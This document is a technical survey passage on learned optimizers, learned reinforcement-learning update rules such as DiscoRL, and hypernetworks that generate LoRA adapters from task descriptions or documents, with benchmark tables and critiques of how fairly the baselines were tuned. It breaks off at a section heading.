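The theory of what goes wrong is clearest for width. A unit in a layer with n inputs typically starts with random weights of size about 1/√n. If each input is 1 or −1, the weighted inputs largely cancel when summed, so the unit's output is about 1 in size at any width.

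An update moves all the weights in directions that push the output the same way, rather than at random. If each weight in a layer with n inputs moves by 0.001, the output changes by 0.001 × n. With 100 inputs the change is 0.1, which is reasonable, but with 10,000 inputs it is 10, which is much larger than the original output. An optimizer that has learned a good step size on narrow networks will therefore take steps that are far too large on wide ones.

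The maximal update parametrization (μP) corrects for this by dividing the updates of such layers by their width and rescaling the starting weights and the output layer to match. One step then changes the network's outputs by about the same amount at every width. Researchers first used μP to reuse a small model's learning rate on a large one.

In *μLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) derived the corresponding rules for two learned optimizer designs. With the same meta-training compute, the optimizers that followed these rules did substantially better on networks wider than those in meta-training. They also did better on networks five times as deep and on runs 25 times as long, which Thérien and colleagues hadn't expected because the rules only deal with width. An earlier version of *μLO* reports that each optimizer took less than 250 GPU-hours of meta-training and often matched or beat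 VeLO on wide models. So a scaling rule derived by hand can achieve at least part of what VeLO's enormous task collection was meant to achieve.

### Celo2 and ELO

Later systems needed even less meta-training. *Celo* (2025) took 24 GPU-hours and Celo2 only 4.5. Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo2 along all three axes.

Celo2 was tested by training language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights. The largest, which has the architecture of a small GPT-3, is about a million times the size of the networks in Celo2's meta-training. Celo2 remained stable at every size and outperformed VeLO and tuned AdamW. The two smaller models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, the usual ratio for such tests, but the largest was trained on only 10 to save compute.

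In a test of run length, Celo2 trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in its meta-training. It matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps and beat AdamW. However, all the optimizers began to overfit at around 66% accuracy. On three Atari games, Celo2 earned about as much reward as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at a much lower level. This is impressive for an update rule meta-trained only on classifiers of 8 × 8 images, although its design is so close to Muon's that it had much of what it needed before meta-training.

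Huang and colleagues then meta-trained the Celo2 design with ELO, using longer runs and an expert to imitate, and compared the result with AdamW and Muon. ELO-Celo2 achieved the lowest validation loss on GPT-2 models with 30 million and 124 million weights. On a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on about 10 billion tokens of text, Muon had the lowest loss, but ELO-Celo2 still beat AdamW and did much better than the original Celo2. Huang and colleagues say that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones do, and suggest adding μP and meta-training on more than four tiny tasks.

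On ImageNet they compared only AdamW and learned optimizers, and did not include Muon. The table gives the percentage of validation images that each network classified correctly, averaged over three runs:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Plain MLP optimizer | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Plain MLP optimizer with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
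| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

ELO most improved the plain MLP optimizer, which has no Newton–Schulz step and had failed badly on the transformer. It improved Celo2 by about half a percentage point or less. ELO-Celo2 beats AdamW by more than two points on the transformer but by only 0.3 on the convolutional network.

### Augmentation tuned for AdamW

These accuracies depend on the strength of data augmentation, which is separate from the update rule. Image models usually train on altered copies of each picture, made by cropping, flipping or recoloring it, so that they don't memorize the originals. Huang and colleagues varied the strength of this augmentation for each optimizer. On the vision transformer, AdamW did best with four randomly chosen operations per image, and the learned optimizers did best with six. The learned optimizers overfit with four, and AdamW's accuracy fell with six.

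The table above therefore compares each optimizer at its own best setting. Someone who swapped a learned optimizer into an existing AdamW recipe would see a worse result and might wrongly blame the optimizer. Likewise, comparing the optimizers only with the stronger augmentation would be unfair to AdamW.

It isn't clear why the learned optimizers overfit more, but the problem doesn't seem to be common to all such systems. In the ImageNet tests by Rezk and colleagues, VeLO's training loss was more than twice Adam's, but its validation loss was lower. Overfitting may also matter less for language models, because pretraining on text typically involves little repetition, whereas the ImageNet runs used each picture about 80 times. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that, at least with hand-designed optimizers, training and validation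 losses on text follow much the same trend whichever optimizer is used.

### Recombining past gradients

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* presented an optimizer in October 2026 that keeps past gradients in slots and needs no tuning. A small transformer sets how much the average gradient in each slot contributes to the next update, and it does this once for each group of up to 256 weights. Meta-training took only 0.87 GPU-hours and used four networks with 2,142 to 8,450 weights and runs of 160 steps.

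The main language result is on BERT-Tiny, a model with 4.4 million weights that fills in missing words. The new optimizer reached a loss of 3.462, compared with 3.781 for Adam at default settings and 3.636 for Adam with a tuned learning rate. In the new optimizer's runs, however, Adam still trained the embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers, and the output head, which turns the model's final state into word predictions. The two transformer layers hold only about 0.4 million weights, so Adam was training roughly nine-tenths of the network. When the learned optimizer updated all the weights, the loss was 3.755 and varied a lot from run to run.

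On GPT-Tiny, which has 6.9 million weights and predicts the next word, the mixed version reached a loss of 4.280. Default Adam reached 4.285, tuned Adam 4.270, and AdEMAMix, a hand-designed optimizer that also uses old gradients, 4.246. On BERT-Base, which has 109.5 million weights, the new optimizer and Adam tied at 7.410. This tie is weak evidence about scaling, because 7.410 is about twice the loss the tiny model achieved on the same kind of data, which suggests that neither optimizer trained the large model properly.

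The same work is useful as a side-by-side test of several learned optimizers, all without any tuning for the task. It covers twelve small tasks and gives the average improvement over Adam at default settings:

| Optimizer | Tuned for each task | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-history optimizer (mixed with Adam on text) | No | 5.3% |
| VeLO | No | 4.5% |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | 3.7% |
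| Adam | Yes | 2.9% |
| AdamW | Yes | 2.8% |
| μLO | No | 0.4% |
| Celo2 | No | −6.0% |

VeLO still does well on small models, as it did in 2022. Celo2 did poorly because it is designed for users to tune the learning rate, which wasn't tuned here. But nine of the twelve tasks train networks to classify the nodes of a graph from 60 to 140 labeled examples, so the average mostly measures how well a model does with very little data. The tuned optimizers also ran without learning-rate decay, which almost all serious training runs use.

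### How much is left after fair tuning

Comparisons among hand-designed optimizers have the same weakness, and Wen and colleagues measured its effect. They tested AdamW and ten alternatives on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer separately, adjusting one setting at a time until no further change helped noticeably. For the largest, they chose settings using a formula fitted to the best settings at smaller sizes.

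They define speedup in terms of training data. First they fit a curve to AdamW's results,

L(D) = α · D^(−B) + β

where D is the number of training tokens and L is the final loss. From this curve they read off how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If Muon reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.3×.

Papers on new optimizers often report speedups of 2×. Wen and colleagues got as large a speedup by changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million weights. Against a properly tuned AdamW, the best optimizers reached speedups of 1.4× on the smallest models and only about 1.1× at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, the lower loss no longer led to better results on standard benchmarks, where models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% and those trained with Muon 66.98%. A curve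 fitted to the losses predicts that AdamW will be slightly ahead of Muon at 7 billion weights, although that is a long extrapolation.

Wen and colleagues didn't test any optimizers that are themselves neural networks. The closest they tested was Lion, a short formula found by automated search. Lion had originally appeared to beat Adam on many tasks, but in this study it performed about as well as AdamW, with a disadvantage that grew with model size.

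Their findings give reasons to be careful with the 2026 results. Moudgil and colleagues argue that their AdamW baseline is strong because they searched widely for its learning rate and weight decay. But they left the decay rate of its squared-gradient average at 0.999. For the corresponding average in Celo2 they chose 0.95, after finding that 0.999 raised the loss of the 30-million-weight language model from 3.812 to 3.893. AdamW might have gained from the same change. On the 1.3-billion-weight model, they used a learning rate of 0.0002 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues generally found values at least 20 times higher, from 0.004 to 0.008, best on models with 520 million weights. The set-ups differ, so this doesn't prove that AdamW could have done better.

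Huang and colleagues tried seven learning rates per optimizer, each about 3.2 times the one before. Wen and colleagues found that doubling the best learning rate can remove much of one optimizer's lead over another. The close result between ELO-Celo2 and Muon on small models could therefore depend on which optimizer had a tested learning rate near its best one.

A finer search could just as well favor the learned optimizer. But its lead over Muon disappears at 1.3 billion weights, much as Muon's own lead over AdamW shrinks. If the 1.1× figure roughly carries over to the runs by Huang and colleagues, then AdamW and Muon are only about 10% apart at this size, and ELO-Celo2 lies between them.

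### Time, memory and tuning

Most of these comparisons count steps or tokens, but whoever pays for a training run cares about time and hardware. Moudgil and colleagues report that a step with Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long as one with Adam, so Celo2 saves time only if it reaches the same loss in less than about 77% of the steps Adam needs. With a 1.1× advantage, it would need about 91% of the steps, and the run would take longer than with Adam.

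This overhead comes from the Newton–Schulz step. Celo2-base, which omits that step, takes no longer than Adam, and the small MLP itself seems to add very little time. The overhead also depends on the implementation. According to Wen and colleagues, good code can keep the extra time for optimizers such as Muon below 10%, and there is no obvious reason why Celo2 couldn't benefit from the same code.

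Memory is harder to reduce. Adam stores three numbers per weight, including the weight itself, and Celo2 stores about five. For a model with 1.3 billion weights and four bytes per number, that is about 16 GB for Adam and 26 GB for Celo2. The gradient-history optimizer needs still more. In runs of 250,000 steps, it kept 18 averages, each as large as the gradient. Limiting it to six made little difference to the results in shorter runs, but that is still three times as many as Adam keeps.

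Learned optimizers originally promised to help most with tuning. On a vision transformer with 4.8 million weights, the search for AdamW's best settings took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours, more than eight times the GPU time needed to meta-train the gradient-history optimizer. The tuned AdamW reached 33.5% accuracy, against 31.2% for the gradient-history optimizer. An optimizer like this or VeLO can still be a sensible choice for someone who trains many small models and doesn't want to tune each one.

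The promise of tuning-free training matters less to developers of large models, because they can tune on small models and extrapolate, as Wen and colleagues did. When they checked their formula for AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, its settings gave a loss within 0.003 of what a full search achieved. Celo2's designers gave up tuning-free training to make it work at that scale, so its users have to search for a learning rate and a weight decay, as they would with AdamW.

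### Use in large training runs

There appears to be no public record of a frontier language model trained with a learned optimizer. Do and colleagues reported that the developers of the highest-scoring models, where they disclose their optimizer, use AdamW, Muon or a variant of one of them. In 2025, Wen and colleagues could name only one notable exception to AdamW in real pretraining, Kimi K2, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot trained with a version of Muon. Other developers may be using learned optimizers without saying so, but the published results give them little reason to use one. Moudgil and colleagues hope their work will eventually make it possible to train foundation models with learned optimizers.

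## Learned rules for reinforcement learning

A learned optimizer is trained to reduce a given loss. A learned trainer can also change the loss itself, by setting the targets that the target model has to match. In the one-weight example, where L(w) = (w − 3)², a learned optimizer could change how w moves to 3, while a learned target would replace the 3. Researchers call both of these learned update rules.

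Learned targets have had their clearest success in reinforcement learning, where no dataset supplies the right answers.

### Where the targets come from

In reinforcement learning, the target model is an agent that acts in an environment such as a video game. It takes in the current state, and its policy π assigns a probability to each possible action. After each action the environment returns a reward, such as points scored. The aim is to maximize the return,

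G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more.

A reward doesn't show which action would have been best, and it may arrive long after the action that earned it. Most hand-designed methods therefore train the agent to predict its return from each state, called the state's value. They often set the target by bootstrapping, which uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 2, and it values the next state at 10. The target for the current state is then 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If the agent had predicted 7, gradient descent moves the prediction towards 11. The action also turned out better than expected, so the method makes it more likely. DQN, A2C and PPO, the standard baselines in this field, all rely on such predictions.

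In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) kept these targets and learned only the descent rule. Their optimizer, OPEN, is a recurrent network that replaces Adam while PPO's hand-written loss stays in place. Its inputs include the gradient, how far training has progressed and how inactive each neuron has become. It outputs a direction and a magnitude, plus the size of the random noise to add to the policy's weights so that the agent tries new behavior. After meta-training on one environment or a small set, OPEN matched or beat the usual optimizers.

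OPEN's meta-objective is the agent's final return rather than PPO's loss, so it can learn to depart from that loss when doing so increases the return. For example, the noise does not reduce the loss. But every gradient OPEN receives still comes from targets that people defined.

### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), in which a network defines the targets as well. The agent outputs a policy and a vector y of 30 numbers that add up to 1, and nobody specifies what y should predict.

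The learned trainer is an LSTM that reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards, from the last step to the first. At each step it receives the reward, a flag for whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave to its chosen action, and y for the current and next states. It never sees the states or actions themselves, so the same LSTM works in environments with different screens and controls. It outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ, and the agent's weights change in proportion to

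∇ log π(a|s) · π̂ − α ∇ KL(y ‖ ŷ)

where a is the chosen action and s is the state. A positive π̂ makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the last term pulls y towards ŷ with a strength set by α.

At the start of meta-training, y has no meaning and doesn't affect the agent's actions. It becomes useful only if the LSTM learns both to give y some content and to use that content when computing π̂, and the outer loop has to find both at once. The outer loop backpropagates the return through the agent's updates, but only over short windows to save memory, so it has the same truncation bias as learned optimizers.

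Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG on 15 variations of toy tasks, mostly small grids in which an agent collects objects. LPG beat A2C on most of these tasks. A version that kept a conventional value function and learned only π̂ did much worse. The learned y contained the conventional values, which a small network could read off almost as accurately as from a standard method. The network could also recover values for lower discount factors, which a single value prediction doesn't contain.

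LPG then trained agents to play Atari games, which are far more complex than anything in its meta-training. The agents beat human scores on 14 games, although A2C was still better overall.

### DiscoRL, step by step

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) scaled the idea up in DiscoRL, which they published in *Nature*. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of that paper, describes the agent's outputs and the training procedure. One round of discovery runs as follows:

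1. A population of agents acts in many environments, one environment per agent. Each agent outputs a policy π, a prediction y about the current state and a prediction z about each action in that state. Neither y nor z has a preset meaning. The agent also predicts action values and makes an auxiliary prediction about its policy, and people defined what both of these mean.
2. A meta-network, which all the agents share, reads short segments of their experience backwards. It receives their outputs, the rewards and the episode endings.
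3. The meta-network outputs targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ. Unlike in LPG, π̂ is now a full set of action probabilities.
4. Each agent takes a gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the targets. Its loss is D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) plus the terms for the two hand-defined outputs, where D is a distance similar to KL.
5. After several such steps, the outer loop estimates how the agents' returns depend on ω, the weights of the meta-network, and changes ω to raise them.

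Suppose an agent gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each and the meta-network sets targets of 0.7 and 0.3. With KL as the distance, the slope of the loss with respect to the first action's raw score is the probability minus the target, 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so gradient descent raises that score. The meta-network supplies the targets, while ordinary backpropagation and a hand-designed optimizer update the policy towards them.

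The outer loop changes ω using the chain rule:

∇_ω J ≈ E[(∇_ω θ)(∇_θ J)]

J is the expected return and θ is the agent's weights. The first factor is how a slight change to the meta-network would have changed the agent's weights, and the second is how that change in the weights would affect the return. If shifting towards 0.7 led to higher returns, the outer loop strengthens whatever in the meta-network produced that target.

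The first factor takes a lot of memory and time to compute because it requires the gradient of a gradient, a calculation that Andrychowicz and colleagues skipped. DiscoRL uses a more efficient exact method, described in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. The method runs one of the two nested differentiations forwards instead of backwards, which avoids storing the intermediate results of the inner backward pass. In a representative test, this cut active memory by up to 95% and time by up to 25%.

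*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that DiscoRL's agents trained for between 20 million and 200 million steps before new ones replaced them. The rule therefore had to work for both new and experienced agents. When discovery ends, researchers freeze ω and use the meta-network to train new agents.

The released meta-network is small. Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, a community version of it, counts 754,778 parameters.

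### Results on games

The first rule, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* reports an interquartile mean of 13.86 on these games, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. The interquartile mean is the average after dropping the best and worst quarters of the results. Atari scores are normally scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. On that scale, the agents beat random play by almost 14 times as much as the human did, averaged over the middle half of the results.

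Because the outer loop had optimized Disco57 on those same games, 13.86 doesn't show whether the rule generalizes. The results on other benchmarks are better evidence:

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari (57 games) | 13.86, used in discovery | About the same, used in discovery |
| ProcGen (games with generated levels) | Beat published methods | Better, but used in discovery |
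| Crafter (a survival game) | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack (a dungeon game) | Third on the NeurIPS 2021 challenge leaderboard | Better |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | Below Disco103 | Close to MuZero, the best method |

Disco57's place on the NetHack leaderboard is notable because its agents had no hand-made subtasks or extra rewards for that game. Disco103 was discovered using the Disco57 environments plus ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, for a total of 103. It did better than Disco57 on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not used to discover either rule. Its discovery also used more compute and more agents (206 instead of 128), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more varied environments.

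Discovery took 64 hours on 1,024 TPUv3 cores for Disco57 and 60 hours on 2,048 cores for Disco103. Disco103 therefore used about 170 core-months, compared with VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months, although the hardware isn't directly comparable. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, as much experience as three ordinary full-length Atari runs.

All of these benchmarks are games or game-like tasks with a fixed list of actions. They don't test how well the rule would work for controlling a robot, where actions are continuous, or for training a language model.

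### What the rule learned to predict

Oh and colleagues found that the predictions y and z capture upcoming events over moderate timescales and often spike shortly before a large reward. They also contain information about the entropy of the agent's future policy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions and low when it concentrates it on one. The parts of the screen that most affect these predictions differ from those that most affect the policy and the value output.

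The meta-network uses these predictions to set targets. When the researchers altered predictions for future states, the targets for the current state changed substantially, which shows that the rule had developed its own form of bootstrapping. These findings explain some of what the rule does, but *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* describes black-box rules in general as almost completely uninterpretable.

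The targets also depend on a memory that the meta-network carries from one update to the next. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested what this memory does in Disco103 by multiplying all the rewards in Catch, a simple game, by a constant. With its memory intact, the rule trained good agents at multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule worked only from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule work with very small rewards in Catch, but resetting it made no such difference in a simplified version of Breakout.

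Luo also found that an apparent strength of Disco103 came from the baseline's settings. When the controls in Catch were reversed, Disco103 seemed to recover far better than DQN, but DQN was still learning from a large store of old experience in which the controls worked the other way. With stores of equal size, DQN did slightly better than Disco103, and its lead grew when Luo emptied its store at the reversal.

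### Discovery on random games

Designing 103 environments takes work, so Gaspard tested whether random neural networks could provide them. In each GREMLIN game, the state is a list of 32 numbers, and a random network determines how the agent's four actions change it. Half the reward depends on choosing the same action as a second random network, and the other half on a third network's score for the resulting state. Gaspard kept only games in which a version of DQN learned to beat simple repeated action patterns, and chose 16 of them for discovery.

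The discovery run used 224.8 million steps and about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games: the 16 training games, four held-out random games and six games designed by people. DQN was better on all but one of them. The table gives the average returns on the six human-designed games after 4 million steps:

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
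|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The improvement from the first column to the second shows that what a rule learns from random games can carry over to real ones. Because there was only one discovery run, it isn't clear how reliably this happens or whether more training would close the gap to DQN.

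In the same table, Disco103, the rule that set records on Atari, lost to DQN on four of the six games, including two from Atari. Gaspard's agents were small networks that took the game's memory as input instead of its screen, and they trained for a fraction of the usual time. Disco103's advantage evidently doesn't extend to every kind of agent and every length of training.

### Learning alongside a partner

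In cooperative tasks, an agent's partner may be learning too, so the agent's environment changes as the partner improves. Disco103's discovery did not include learning partners. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

In Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. Teams that had trained together scored 18.49 with MAPPO and 2.81 with Disco103. When Luo and Li paired the trained agents with ten unfamiliar partners, Disco103 scored 9.96 and MAPPO 2.99. They attribute this reversal to rigid habits in MAPPO's agents, which spent 28% of the time colliding with or blocking unfamiliar partners, compared with 13% for Disco103's agents.

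But both sets of agents scored higher before any training, by 3.38 points for Disco103 and 9.81 for MAPPO. Two of the ten partners follow scripts that can make and deliver soup. With these two partners, untrained agents scored about 64, agents trained with Disco103 scored 47, and agents trained with MAPPO scored 11. Agents therefore score well largely by staying out of a competent partner's way, and Disco103's higher score isn't evidence that its agents learned to cook better.

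In a navigation task, Disco103's teams were well behind MAPPO's after about 131,000 steps but slightly ahead after about 1.05 million, with an average return of 1.83 against 1.74. However, they got both agents to their goals in only 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO's. Disco103's teams seem to have learned to get close to the goals, which the return partly rewards, without always reaching them.

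Disco103 was also more sensitive than MAPPO to how its partner learned. In a task where two agents fly in formation and one shelters the other from the wind, Luo and Li let the partner learn either from flights with the agent or from separate flights. Disco103 did much worse when the partner learned from separate flights, while MAPPO's results hardly changed. MAPPO did better than Disco103 in both cases.

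### Intermediate goals and the outer reward

DiscoRL's meta-network sets an agent's intermediate goals only in the sense that, at each update, it chooses the action probabilities and predictions that the agent's outputs should move towards. These targets change with the agent's experience and the rule's memory. The agent doesn't read them as instructions, and they needn't become goals that it pursues when it acts.

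The agent's policy loss measures only the distance to its target, so an agent could match a bad target perfectly and receive no reward. Reward affects the policy indirectly, because the meta-network takes rewards as inputs when it computes the targets. During discovery, reward also determines how ω changes. A target that makes an agent predict its own future entropy is kept only if agents trained with such targets go on to receive more reward.

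This second role ends when researchers freeze the rule. In a new environment, rewards still affect the targets, but poor results no longer change how the meta-network computes them. Two of the five agents that Gaspard trained with GREMLIN on Space Invaders ended with scores of 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule's average of 150. Such returns would have altered ω during discovery, but in the test the agents kept training on the targets the frozen rule gave them.

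## Hypernetworks: networks that output another network's weights

In DiscoRL, a learned network sets the targets, but gradient descent still makes every change to the agent's weights. A hypernetwork outputs the weights themselves, computing them in one forward pass from a condition c, such as a document or the description of a task:

θ = H(c; φ)

Here φ stands for the hypernetwork's own weights. Most current systems keep the weights θ₀ of a pretrained target model fixed and generate only an addition to them, so θ = θ₀ + H(c; φ). The same condition c always gives the same weights, whereas the weight generators in the next section sample new ones each time.

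### How gradients reach the hypernetwork

A hypernetwork usually learns from the target model's loss, which depends on φ only through the generated weights. The chain rule therefore gives

∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂θ) · (∂θ/∂φ)

The first factor is the gradient that ordinary training would apply to the target model. Here, that gradient passes to the hypernetwork instead, where the second factor converts it into a change in φ.

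Suppose each task has a number c and the loss (w − 3c)², so its best weight is 3c. Let the hypernetwork be w = φc, with φ starting at 1. For c = 2 it outputs w = 2, although the best weight is 6. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. Raising φ by 1 raises w by 2, so the slope with respect to φ is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, φ rises to 1.8 and the generated weight to 3.6. Further steps bring φ close to 3. For a new task with c = 5, the hypernetwork then outputs about 15, the best weight, without a gradient being computed for that task. This works only because the best weight for the new task is also 3c.

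With a LoRA adapter, the adapted matrix is W + sBA, where s is a scaling constant. If G is the gradient with respect to this matrix, B receives the gradient s·G·Aᵀ and A receives s·Bᵀ·G. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the generator learns only through these two gradients. If A and B both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and training would never begin. Starting only B at zero, as in ordinary LoRA, avoids this because B still receives a gradient.

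Training requires backpropagating the error through the target model, even though that model's weights stay frozen. The network that encodes the condition needs only a forward pass, unless it has trainable parts too.

### From whole networks to adapters

*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Schmidhuber's 1992 work and the name to *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016). Ha and colleagues used a small network to generate the weights of each layer of an image classifier from a short code learned for that layer. This greatly reduced the number of weights to train, with some loss of accuracy. The method compressed one network but couldn't produce weights for a new one.

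Graph hypernetworks take in an architecture as a graph, whose nodes are operations such as convolutions, and output all of its weights. In *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures* (2021), Boris Knyazev and colleagues tested one on architectures absent from its training. It generated all 24 million weights of a ResNet-50 in less than a second, and the resulting network correctly classified 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Ordinary training takes such a network above 90%. On ImageNet, the best generated networks ranked the right label among the five most likely for almost half of the images, compared with over 90% for a trained ResNet-50. The 2023 follow-up, *Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?*, used a larger hypernetwork and presented its output mainly as a starting point for ordinary training, which then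 converged faster.

The size of the output is a further obstacle for language models. One 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If the last layer of the hypernetwork is a linear map from a code of 512 numbers, it needs 512 weights per entry, or about 8.6 billion weights to generate that one matrix. A 7-billion-parameter language model has fewer weights than that across all of its more than two hundred matrices.

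A rank-8 adapter for the same matrix has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, so the hypernetwork's last layer needs about 34 million weights. A rank-r adapter reduces the output from d_out·d_in numbers per matrix to r(d_out + d_in), as *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains. This is why nearly all current work on language models generates adapters. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) did so with an older type of adapter, and *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) generated LoRA adapters from lists of a dialect's features.

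### Adapters from a task description

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generates an adapter from a short description of a task. An embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork combines this list with codes for the layer and the type of matrix, and outputs A and B for that matrix. Since the layer is one of its inputs, the hypernetwork can use the same output head for every layer.

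Even so, most of its weights are in the output heads. In *Zhyper*, Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) count 55 million weights in the rank-8 version for Mistral-7B, which adapts two types of matrix. With a code of 512 numbers, the heads would need 34 million weights for the larger type and 21 million for the smaller, together almost the entire total.

One way to train the hypernetwork is to fine-tune an ordinary adapter for each task, then train the hypernetwork to reproduce those adapters. This compresses hundreds of adapters into one network, but each adapter must first be trained by gradient descent. The other way is to backpropagate the task error through the target model, as described above. Charakorn and colleagues found that, with this second method, performance on unseen tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew.

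Abdalla and colleagues compared the second version with several alternatives on ten benchmarks, none of which were in the training data:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct alone | 55.8 |
| With the task description in the prompt | 60.6 |
| With three worked examples in the prompt | 61.0 |
| One ordinary adapter, fine-tuned on all the training tasks | 65.4 |
| Zhyper | 65.9 |
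| Text-to-LoRA | 66.4 |

Text-to-LoRA clearly beats prompting. But the ordinary adapter, which is the same for every task, scores within one point of Text-to-LoRA, and Abdalla and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the last three rows. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on 479 training datasets rather than from tailoring the adapter to the description. Adapters fine-tuned separately on each benchmark still do better, averaging 73.0 against 69.1 for Text-to-LoRA on the nine benchmarks with results for both. Most of that gap comes from a single test of common-sense reasoning.

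Zhyper learns one fixed pair A and B for each matrix, and its hypernetwork outputs only r numbers, which scale the adapter's r components. At rank 8, it outputs eight numbers per matrix instead of tens of thousands. Zhyper has 4.2 million trainable weights and scores half a point lower than a version of Text-to-LoRA with 110 million.

### Adapters from a document

A fixed adapter can't replace a document, because the document contains facts that the target model may not know. The usual ways to supply such facts are to put the document in the prompt, which uses memory and time with every question, or to train the facts into the weights. One form of training is context distillation, in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher has the document in its prompt, and the student learns to give the same answers without it. This normally requires a separate training run for every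 document.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train a hypernetwork to do the same job in one forward pass. The loss for a document c, a question x and an answer y is

L = KL( p(y | x, c; θ₀) ‖ p(y | x; θ₀ + H(c; φ)) )

The first distribution comes from the unmodified model with the document in its prompt, and the second from the adapted model without it. If the document names a town and the teacher gives that name a probability of 0.9, the loss falls as the adapted model's probability approaches 0.9. Doc-to-LoRA generates the adapter as follows:

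1. The frozen target model processes the document once, and the hypernetwork receives the activations from every layer.
2. In each layer, eight learned queries use attention to collect information from all the tokens. The result is always eight vectors, however long the document is.
3. An output head turns each vector into one row of A and one column of B, which gives an adapter of rank 8.
4. If the document is too long to process at once, the system splits it into chunks, generates an adapter for each and stacks them. K chunks give a rank of 8K.

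The main version has 309 million trainable weights and adapts one matrix per layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. It was trained on about 3.2 million passages, mostly educational web pages with ten generated questions each.

*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the target model as the encoder, but appends 148 learned memory tokens to the document and attaches a trainable adapter to the encoder. A small transformer then processes the memory tokens' activations from all layers. It alternates between exchanging information across layers and across tokens, so later layers can influence the weights generated for earlier ones. In Doc-to-LoRA, by contrast, the adapter for a layer depends only on the activations that enter that layer.

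SHINE needs no large output head. Its target, Qwen3-8B, has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so the 148 memory tokens hold 606,208 numbers per layer. A rank-8 adapter for all the main matrices in a layer is exactly this size, so SHINE just reshapes the numbers into A and B. A linear head with a 512-number code would need about 11 billion weights to produce adapters for the whole model.

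SHINE also uses a different loss: ordinary next-token prediction on the actual text, without a teacher. In the first stage, which used 6 billion tokens, the adapted model had to reproduce a text from the adapter alone, or complete it when the hypernetwork had received only the first 70 to 90%. In the second stage, it learned to answer questions. The choice of loss may matter. Charakorn and colleagues compared the two types halfway through Doc-to-LoRA's training and found that distillation reached 81.9% of the score obtained with the document in the prompt, while next-token prediction reached 76.3%. CLIK, a later system by Zhong and colleagues, combines the two approaches by exchanging information across layers and learning by distillation.

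### Compared with long prompts and fine-tuning

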